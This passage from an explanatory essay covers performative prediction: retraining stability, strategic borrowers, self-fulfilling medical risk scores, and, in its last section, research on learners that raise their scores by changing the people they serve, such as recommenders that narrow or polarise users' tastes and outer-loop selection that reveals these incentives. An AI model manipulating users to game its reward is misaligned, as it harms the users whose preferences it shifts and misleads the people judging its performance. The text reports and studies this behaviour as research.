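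If a small change in the prediction can make behaviour jump, there may be no stable point. Suppose a navigation app predicts the chance of a jam on the main road, and drivers avoid that road whenever the prediction is 50% or more. After a prediction of 100%, the road is clear, so the next version predicts 0%. Everyone then takes the main road and it jams, so the version after that predicts 100% again. The predictions keep alternating and are wrong every time. The performative optimum is to predict 50% every day. Drivers then avoid the road, so it is always clear and the prediction is always off by 50 percentage points.

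Retraining can still settle when a system doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but it is no longer guaranteed to. In the patrol model of Ensign and colleagues, when district A has almost no patrols, a small increase in its share of the record increases its share of the next finds by 1.2 times as much. That response is too strong for the theorem to apply, but the patrols still settle, with every officer in A.

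### The coin example

Perdomo and colleagues show how the stable point and the optimum differ with a biased coin whose odds depend on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a bank. Let X be +1 for a borrower who once missed a payment and −1 for one who never did, and let Y be 1 if the borrower defaults. The bank predicts a default probability of ½ + θX and charges more interest when the prediction is higher, which makes default more likely. The true probability is

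P(Y = 1) = ½ + μX + aθX,

where μ is how far each kind of borrower's default rate lies from 50% before any reaction, and a is the strength of the reaction. The loss is the squared error, (Y − ½ − θX)². On any set of data, the best prediction is the observed default rate, so retraining replaces θ with μ + aθ.

With μ = 0.1 and a = 0.25, a bank that starts from θ = 0 gets 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, and approaches the stable point μ/(1 − a) = 0.133. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance. The performative risk works out as

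PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2a)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2a) = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate when X = +1 | Actual default rate when X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| After two | 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.2328 |
| Stable point | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Performative optimum | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

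The stable model's predictions are exactly right. The optimal model overstates one group's risk by five percentage points and understates the other's by the same amount, but its error is lower. Squared error is the sum of the outcome's own uncertainty, p(1 − p), and the squared gap between the prediction and the true rate p. The optimal model's gap adds 0.0025 to its error, but its predictions make borrowers more predictable, which reduces the uncertainty from 0.2322 to 0.2275. Under the optimal model, 650 of every 1,000 borrowers with a missed payment default instead of 633, and 350 of every 1,000 without one default instead of 367.

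Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing performative risk *learning* and *steering*. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data so that a lower error is possible. When the bank moves from the stable point to the optimum, its loss on the existing data rises from 0.2322 to 0.2367, but the change in borrowers' behaviour then lowers its loss by 0.0067, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

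A stronger reaction widens the gap. With a = 0.6, retraining still converges to a correct prediction, that 75% of borrowers with a missed payment will default. The optimum is to predict that all of them will default. Under that prediction, 90% do, and the risk falls from 0.1875 to 0.10.

A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. Suppose a = −0.25, and that 60% of the students in a high-risk group would drop out if the school treated everyone alike. At the stable point, the school predicts 58%, gives these students extra help, and 58% drop out. At the optimum, it predicts 56.7%, gives them less help than at the stable point, and 58.3% drop out. The optimum has a lower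 squared error because the outcome is slightly easier to predict there, so a school that judged its model only by accuracy would prefer it even though students get less help.

Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for these gains, because each update treats the latest data as fixed. A learner that can compare its effects across many releases might find them. Retraining can even undo them. If the bank starts at the optimum, θ = 0.2, and retrains, the best fit to its data is θ = 0.15. On the same data, this change lowers the loss from 0.2300 to 0.2275, but after release the loss is 0.2313, higher than before the update.

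### How close is close enough?

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that when the loss is strongly convex and reactions are weak, stable points and optima are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when an example moves by one unit. This bound is often much larger than the actual distance. In the bank example with a = 0.25 and θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.067. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind the result can fail even for simple reactions, and cite *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) for cases in which retraining is provably worse than the best available model.

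Even where a company could reach the optimum, it may not want to. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against applying these methods to election forecasts. A forecaster could model how voters react and retrain until the forecast accounted for their reactions, but Kehrenberg and colleagues prefer a simple forecast that outsiders can audit and that is not designed to manipulate anyone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a broader disagreement, taken from Khosrowi, between an "appraisal" view, on which a prediction's influence may be valuable, and a "mitigation" view, on which modellers should try to counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory. If modellers let their values shape predictions, the predictions may lose credibility, but if they cancel every effect, they may also cancel the good ones. The bank and school examples suggest a reason to judge the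 accuracy of predictions separately from their effects, because performative risk measures only accuracy and does not include the harm of a default or a dropout.

The theory also has no baseline without a model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that D(θ) describes what happens under each possible release, but not what happens without one. In the bank example, even θ = 0 means that the bank gives every borrower a prediction of 50%. We can therefore use the theory to rank models, but not to tell whether using one was better than using none.

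How much a company could gain by steering depends on its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe *performative power*, the largest average change a company could cause in its users' data through the decisions open to it. A traffic app, for example, can move a jam from one road to another only if enough drivers use it. A company without this power can gain only by learning to predict its users better. In one simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms that offer interchangeable services have none, because users can switch between them.

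### People who adapt to the rule

So far, borrowers and students have reacted to their treatment without trying to change the prediction. In *strategic classification*, people know the rule and alter what it measures to get a better result. This is a special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) results from people changing their details as long as doing so leaves them better off overall. As *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes, the performative optimum is then a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best move for a player who goes first and anticipates the response.

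Retraining can stop halfway, as in this invented example. A bank finds that past borrowers with savings of at least $5,000 repaid and that the others didn't, so it lends to anyone who can show $5,000. Applicants' savings range from $3,000 to $8,000, with one applicant at each dollar amount. Topping up an account for a day costs 10 cents per dollar, and the loan is worth $100 to each applicant, so people will add as much as $1,000. The 1,000 applicants with $4,000 to $4,999 all top up to $5,000, get their loans and don't repay.

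Each time the bank retrains, it raises its cut-off by $100. At $5,100 it makes 900 bad loans, and at $5,200 it makes 800. It stops at $5,500, when 1,000 people are topping up to exactly the cut-off and half of them are good borrowers. Judging by these data, a cut-off of $5,600 would turn away 600 good borrowers to avoid 500 bad ones. But if the bank tried $6,000 anyway, the good borrowers would top up further, the bad ones would find that too expensive, and the bank would make no bad loans.

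That perfect result costs good borrowers money. At a cut-off of $6,000, the 1,000 applicants with real savings of $5,000 to $6,000 pay a total of $50,000 to show that they are good borrowers. At a cut-off of $5,500, good borrowers pay $12,500. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a related result from Jagadeesan and colleagues, who found that, among a broad range of assumptions about behaviour, the standard assumption that applicants are perfectly rational leads to the optimal rules that burden applicants most.

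Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated version of this problem, using records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. Simulated applicants could change three of their ten features: how much of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. These changes lowered an applicant's predicted risk but did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly to the model, and never settled when they reacted strongly. The team also tried adjusting the model by one small step per release instead of fitting it fully. This method converged for the weaker reactions, even though none of the reaction strengths they tried met its theoretical condition for convergence. Retraining may therefore settle in real systems more often than the theorems guarantee, though the simulation covers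 only one kind of reaction.

The assumptions about applicants are less realistic. Applicants have to know the bank's exact model and calculate their best response to it, but most people see only a decision. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that under these assumptions, stable points can disappear if even a small fraction of people don't adapt. Assuming instead that people respond with some random error gives more robust results.

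### Slow reactions, unknown reactions and neural networks

The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before it. But loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model works. Suppose that in each round of the bank example only a tenth of the data reflects the newest model, and the rest stays as it was in the previous round. Retraining still settles at 0.133, but takes 46 rounds instead of four to get within 0.001 of it. The model first goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.1025, and an engineer who saw such a small second change could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had settled.

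Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended the theorem to settings with this kind of memory. Retraining still converges if the combined influence of the model and the previous data is weak enough, and the bound on the distance between the stable point and the optimum loosens as that influence grows. The extension doesn't shorten the wait, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for companies that have to learn from real releases while people adapt gradually.

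A company also rarely knows D(θ). Retraining is appealing largely because it doesn't require knowing D(θ), but finding the optimum does. Data from a single release are usually not enough to estimate it. If the bank releases θ = 0.1 and sees default rates of 62.5% and 37.5%, these could come from μ = 0.125 and no reaction, or from μ = 0.1 and a = 0.25. To tell these apart, the bank has to vary its predictions. If a second release at θ = 0 gives 60% and 40%, then μ = 0.1 and a = 0.25, as long as the reaction is linear and nothing else changed between the releases. Adding some randomness to the predictions within one release avoids having to assume that nothing else changed. In either case, the bank has to store each prediction with its outcome so that the effect can be estimated later.

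Researchers have developed two main approaches for harder cases. One is to explore by releasing models and using the data from each release to calculate how any other model would have done on it, with a margin for how far the data might shift. This rules out some bad models without releasing them, but models with many adjustable numbers can still require an impractical number of releases. The other approach is to assume a formula for the reaction, fit it to the data and calculate the optimum from it. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that this converged much faster in the experiments of *Outside the Echo Chamber*. If the formula is wrong, however, part of the error remains no matter how much data the company collects.

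The problem is easier when predictions affect only people's outcomes and not their recorded details, as when a school helps a student because of a risk score. The school can then learn how each kind of student responds to each possible prediction, and choose the best prediction for each student. Kim and Perdomo showed that the same learned responses, if accurate enough, can serve different goals. For example, a school could use them first to minimise prediction error and later to increase graduations.

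Neural networks break the theorem's condition on the loss because, as a function of the network's millions of adjustable numbers, the loss has many valleys instead of a single bowl shape. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gets around this by assuming that people react to a model's predictions and not to its internal numbers. The loss then only has to be bowl-shaped as a function of the predictions, and squared error is. Retraining converges again under a matching limit on how much the data change when predictions change. But the proof still assumes that each round finds the best possible network, which training can't guarantee. Li and Wai dropped the bowl-shape condition entirely and proved a weaker result, that the process reaches a model that small adjustments would barely improve on the data that result from using it.

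A company must also decide how often to release its model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) separates updating a model from deploying it, since only deployment changes the data. Its "greedy" method releases the model after every new example, while its "lazy" method collects more and more examples between releases. Both converge under conditions like those of the original theorem. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the greedy method works particularly well when reactions to the model are weak, and the lazy method converges faster when they are stronger. The support desk that updates every night would therefore want to know how strong the reactions to its model are.

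There is very little evidence from real products on whether retraining settles, or on what. To measure D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, a company would have to release many different models and wait for people to adapt to each, which is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset collected this way. Most experiments take a fixed set of real records and add a simulated reaction, often the one from Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation. Studies of real reactions are rare and mostly concern cases where only the outcome changes, such as an evaluation of the system Wisconsin's schools use to predict dropout.

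## Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves in medicine

Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes who dies, so hospital records reflect the care patients received as well as how ill they were. That can mislead a model even if no earlier model influenced the records. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

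The pattern was real, so a test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the pattern would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an *AUC* of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see this and correct it by changing a single number. They could have repaired the networks too, but they worried that the networks contained similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps for pregnant women.

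Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 of the patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. An expert can delete the asthma term or make it raise the predicted risk, but it is hard to estimate from the records how much it should raise it, because they include few asthmatics who went without intensive care.

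### When successful treatment looks like error

Once a model guides care, each update is trained on patient outcomes that the previous version influenced. Suppose 40% of patients with a condition die without treatment and 20% die with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The hospital retrains its model every year on the previous year's patients.

| Year | Predicted risk | What doctors do | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
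|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | Treat nobody | 400 |
| 1 | 40% | Treat everybody | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | Treat nobody | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Treat everybody | 200 |

The prediction in year 1 is *self-defeating* because doctors act on it and stop it from coming true. A check at the end of that year would find half as many deaths as the model predicted, and a check after year 2 would find an error of the same size in the other direction. The first error represents 200 lives saved and the second 200 lives lost, but retraining corrects both in the same way.

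Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of flu vaccination. A high predicted risk persuades people to get vaccinated, so few of them catch flu, and a model trained on that season's records then predicts a low risk for them, which suggests that they no longer need the vaccine.

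Keeping the old records doesn't necessarily help. If the hospital in the example trains on all years so far, with equal numbers of patients in each, the predictions are 40%, 30%, 33%, 30% and 32%. The hospital still treats everybody one year and nobody the next, even though the predictions appear to be settling, because 32% is above the doctors' threshold and 30% is not.

The sharp threshold causes this, as it did with the navigation app. Liley and colleagues studied smoother reactions, in which a higher score leads to somewhat more treatment. They proved that the predictions then have exactly one stable point and swing from one side of it to the other. The predictions settle only if the reaction is weak enough, as with the house prices.

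A model can become accurate through retraining and still lead to poor outcomes. Suppose doctors treat all patients when the predicted risk of death is 40%, half of them when it is 20%, and proportionate numbers in between. With each retraining, the prediction moves from 40% to 20%, then 30%, then 25%, and gradually approaches 26.7%. The final model is accurate, but a third of patients go untreated and 267 in 1,000 die, compared with 200 if doctors treated everybody.

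A hospital may not be able to afford that, but the stable model can also waste a limited budget. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, half the patients are at higher risk than the others, and 42.8% of all patients have the bad outcome under the stable model. Directing the same total effort at only the higher-risk half would reduce this to 42.3%.

Updating can also make a better type of model look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude model that sorted patients into two risk levels, with an average error of 12.4 percentage points. A more detailed model would have had an error of 5.6 points if nobody had acted on the crude model's predictions. When they trained it on patients whose care the crude model had influenced, its error was 19.7 points. A hospital that compared 12.4 with 19.7 would keep the crude model. Liley and colleagues advise comparing the two types on data from the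 same period.

### When withheld care makes the prediction come true

If a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients with a good outlook. A model's prediction that a patient will do badly can then be *self-fulfilling*, because it leads doctors to withhold treatment and the patient then does badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. The centre predicts who will survive six months and treats only those with the best chances. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who tend to die sooner but whose tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

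In an example with invented numbers, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 50 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 30 without it. Under the new policy, total survivors fall from 110 to 90. The model's AUC for predicting survival rises from 0.55 to 0.65, because all the extra deaths are among patients it had already ranked lower.

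van Amsterdam and colleagues count a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release, which can happen whether the model helps or harms. They worked out when a change in AUC is good news in a simple setting with two kinds of patients, where the hospital had previously treated either everybody or nobody.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
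|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

In the first row, successful treatment brings high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen would end a policy that worked. In numerical experiments with a range of treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1. Some policies were harmful and self-fulfilling even when the treatment's effect differed little between the two groups.

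A check of *calibration*, the match between predicted and observed rates, would initially reveal the problem at the cancer centre, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release can't have changed anyone's chances, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only where treatment made no difference.

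Retraining removes this warning, however. The next model predicts 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. That prediction is correct as long as the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy from them, so the harmful policy is stable under further retraining.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives another hypothetical example, involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, and its model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops offering ECMO to such patients, they die, and the retrained model estimates a 0% chance for the next one. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital's records won't show that these patients could now benefit.

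Doctors do use scores in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, but they don't report that it has created a harmful loop.

### Simulations on hospital records

Two teams estimated the effects of feedback by changing some outcomes in real intensive-care records. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used 31,269 records from a hospital where about 10% of patients had died. When their model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, they assumed that doctors gave comfort care instead of treatment, and changed the outcome to death. They set the first model to wrongly flag 20% of survivors, then updated it repeatedly. This false positive rate kept climbing on test patients whose outcomes they had left unchanged,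 while AUC stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order.

Earlier researchers had recommended refitting models on the past year's records to keep up with changes at the hospital, but this was one of the worst methods when feedback was present. Including the original training data slowed the rise in false alarms. In a separate test, a model trained on records up to 1997 and never updated did worse than one updated on unaltered records, but better than one updated on records that feedback had changed.

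The main result depends on the extreme assumption that doctors always trust the model and every patient it wrongly flags dies. Out of 1,000 patients, 900 would normally survive, and the first model wrongly flags 180 of them. If all 180 die, deaths rise from 100 to 280, which a hospital would surely notice. Adam and colleagues found a much smaller effect when doctors were sceptical of the model.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to study models that prevent deaths. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period. Before retraining, they changed some of the deaths it correctly predicted in the next period to survivals. They gave each model a threshold meant to catch 90% of deaths and measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors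 it doesn't flag.

When using the model prevented just 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted, one retraining reduced AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance levelled off after one or two updates. HealthDay (2023) reported that in the published version of the study, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, and no updating method worked in every case.

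Prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. The simulation also assumed that up to 1% of the patients a model had correctly rated low-risk then died of neglect because of that rating. If 10% of patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' data, this adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the model prevents. These patients looked healthy, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths may need to flag many more people like them.

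One model can also damage the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated using one model to warn of kidney injury and then training a second to predict death. When half of the correct kidney warnings led to successful treatment, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data changed to survivals. The second model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%, although it had never been in use.

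These results show what could happen under stated assumptions, but they don't measure how often it happens in hospitals. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that researchers had described such loops in predictive policing but had not yet observed them in healthcare. Balcarcel and colleagues still relied on hypothetical examples in 2025. The asthma pattern came from real patients, but it was caused by doctors' decisions rather than a model's predictions.

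Evidence from a working hospital can also be ambiguous. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. Poor accuracy in such a study could mean that the model doesn't suit the hospital's patients, or that doctors are preventing the outcomes it predicts.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to record whose treatment changed because of a prediction. Vaid recommends this in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, and the team tested two ways to use such records: adding the information to the model's inputs and dropping the affected patients from the training data. Both helped, but neither fully restored specificity. Dropping patients also creates a selective-labels problem, because it removes mainly those at high risk. If doctors treat every high-risk patient, as in year 1 of the example, even careful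 records from that year contain no information about those patients' risk without treatment.

Liley and colleagues also suggest measuring patients again after doctors have responded to the score. Suppose a score in January leads doctors to stop prescribing a dangerous drug. If the next model is trained on January's prescriptions and the following months' outcomes, it will underestimate the danger. Checking prescriptions again in February would show which patients were still taking the drug.

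A more ambitious approach, *prediction under intervention*, estimates each patient's risk under a specified treatment. In the first example, the model would predict a 40% risk without treatment and 20% with it. If every patient seen in a year receives treatment, the new data can update only the 20% estimate, so the next version can keep the 40% estimate and doctors still have a reason to treat. At the cancer centre, the two predictions would have shown that radiotherapy helped only the patients with fast-growing tumours.

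Estimating both numbers is difficult. Balcarcel and colleagues consider randomised trials the ideal source. Ordinary records can also work, unless they leave out something the doctors noticed, as the loan forms did. If doctors tend to treat patients who look especially ill, and nobody records how ill they look, the treatment will appear less effective than it is.

A holdout group of unscored patients avoids this problem. Liley and colleagues recommend one when a hospital can't control treatment or measure patients more often, but they acknowledge the ethical objection that unscored patients lose any benefit the score would have brought them.

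In the example, if 50 of every 1,000 patients go unscored and doctors don't treat them, about ten more people die. An estimate of risk based on only 50 patients is also unreliable. About one time in ten, no more than 15 of them would die, and a model trained on them alone would predict a risk of 30% or less and stop treatment for everybody. With 200 unscored patients, the chance of this mistake falls to about 0.2%, but about 40 more people die. The real number of extra deaths would probably be lower, because unscored patients would still get ordinary care and doctors would treat some of them. The objection to leaving patients unscored is also weaker for a new score that nobody has yet shown to save lives.

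Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer *cluster-randomised trials* for testing whether a model helps patients. In these trials, randomly chosen doctors or wards get access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare patients' outcomes instead of measuring the model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time patients and medical practice may have changed so much that the model needs recalibrating and retesting.

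## When a learner gains by changing the people it serves

A self-induced shift, in which a learner's own behaviour changes its data, can raise the learner's score without making it better at its task. A news app gains this way if it narrows its readers' tastes or drives off readers who click unpredictably. A bank does too if it reaches its performative optimum by making borrowers more predictable. Whether a learner comes to exploit such a shift depends on how it is trained.

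Krueger and colleagues describe this with three distinctions. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise the learner's score, and otherwise *absent*. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance would explain, and otherwise *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it does behave that way. If some readers are easier to predict than others, the incentive to drive off the rest is present. Training that scores each recommendation only on the next click may hide it, while training that scores a month of clicks may reveal it. Even then, a small model might not pursue it, perhaps because it can't predict which stories drive people away. Good behaviour in one model is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, since a larger model trained the same way might pursue it.

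Hiding the incentive to change readers' tastes does not forbid a learner from changing them, and it can still do so by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the learner for keeping tastes fixed, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as reading a convincing article.

### Does a short horizon protect users?

Many recommenders learn only from immediate results, which suggests a reassuring argument:

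- The gains from changing users arrive later.
- Each update rewards only immediate results.
- So training will not lead the learner to change its users.

The claim about delay is plausible for slow changes in taste, but a chatbot can win approval with flattery in a single reply. The claim about updates may be correct, but other steps also decide which model serves users. Krueger and colleagues found that the conclusion can fail even when selection and learning both use only the latest reward.

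They built two "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the supervised test, the learner receives no input and predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both average zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² if a hidden state s is 1, and zero if s is 0. The next state is 0 if the learner's current prediction of y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

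The best prediction at any single step is zero for both numbers, which gives an average total squared error of 2 when σ² = 1. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its error on y₂, but y₁ becomes perfectly predictable from the next step on, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it lowers its error this way, because it is making the task easier.

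The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives ½ more reward at the current step, but a learner that always defects gets −½ a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to make the learner's surroundings more rewarding later, as when a recommender gives up a click today to shape a reader's tastes. A learner meant to maximise only its immediate reward should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Ordinary short-horizon learners almost always passed both tests.

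### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own updates, the *inner loop*, still reward only immediate results. The copying is an *outer loop*, which compares learners after their earlier behaviour has had time to affect their scores.

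Large populations with short intervals often failed both tests, even though success was measured the same way as before. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to do well by cooperating, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Some populations failed even at T = 1, when the outer loop selects only on the latest reward. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the second learner earns ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the first earns −½ because it had defected. After that, both earn −½, and copies of the cooperating learners start to replace them. A few rounds later, all five cooperate again. The latest reward depends partly on a learner's previous move, so selecting on it can favour learners that have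 been cooperating.

Two control experiments separated this effect from the effect of looking further ahead. An outer loop that used a standard reinforcement-learning method to maximise the sum of rewards over each interval produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate, could also fail with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards and to act at random 10% of the time, and it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

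If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, so Q-learning would defect. But a learner that has been cooperating earns ½ only for its first defection. If it keeps defecting, it earns −½ each time, its estimate of the value of defecting drops, and it returns to cooperating. The learner always learned to defect unless it started with one artificial memory of a defection that earned −½ and with its previous move counted as cooperation. With that start, 10 of 30 runs failed, and the failure persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

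Even without population-based training, a company has an outer loop whenever it chooses between versions by results that build up over time. For instance, it might keep the version with the best user retention after a month, or tune settings to increase time spent on the site. Engineers then copy and discard versions by hand.

Suppose two versions of the support desk's assistant solve the same share of each kind of ticket, but one has such an unhelpful tone that half of the customers with hard problems leave. Their departure raises its score from 80% to 84%, as in the earlier example. No nightly update rewarded that version for driving customers away, but a manager who keeps the higher-scoring version selects for this behaviour. Assigning customers to versions at random doesn't prevent this selection, because the unhelpful version really does cause the departures. A one-day test would miss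 them, and a month-long test would favour that version unless the shop also counted lost customers. Choosing the version that keeps the most customers would rule out the unhelpful one, but could favour one that made customers more dependent on the assistant.

### Swapping the learners' surroundings

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, in which several learners run in as many copies of the environment and each moves to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner enters that copy next. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of 10 with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

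It didn't work in their simulated news recommender, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers visited more often if the top article interested them, and seeing a topic at the top made them more interested in it. Some shift was certain, so the experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase it. With population-based training, 20 recommenders became accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. One type of reader typically made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

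When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy. Below that it caused less, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could use the incentive. The results also depended on the audience starting out evenly mixed and changing faster than individual tastes.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift that came with population-based training. The copies began with identical readers but diverged, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. A real company would also have to find several similar audiences that don't influence each other.

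### Recommenders trained for the long term

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards training recommenders for long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning. They simulated users whose tastes could move around a circle. In some parts of the circle, users chose more predictably and so engaged more. Long-horizon training drove most users' tastes into one small region. Short-horizon training did the same to a lesser degree, even though it didn't reward later gains.

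To judge these changes, the team asked how well the same recommendations would have suited users' original tastes and the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a recommender to score well on all three measures at once.

| Recommender | Engagement with current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
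| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender scores best on engagement and worst on each of the other two measures. Training on all three measures reduced engagement by about 30%. In practice a company can't observe tastes directly, so the team also trained a model of users on logged choices. This model correctly ranked the recommenders with and without the penalty, even where its estimates were far off. But neither of the two measures besides engagement defines a good change in taste, and both can penalise harmless changes.

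*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own. Q-learning, this time with future rewards included, found a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning the user's preferences, then showed mostly right-wing posts even though they got few clicks. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts to the user, who had by then become more partisan.

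It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it followed the same phases with users it had not encountered in training. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed them would have raised its later rewards. Training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy, even though a simple alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking to the most successful source.

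Both simulations build in the human weakness that the recommender exploits. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. The results show that learners can find such a weakness if it exists, but not how easily recommendations change real people.

### Experiments on real platforms

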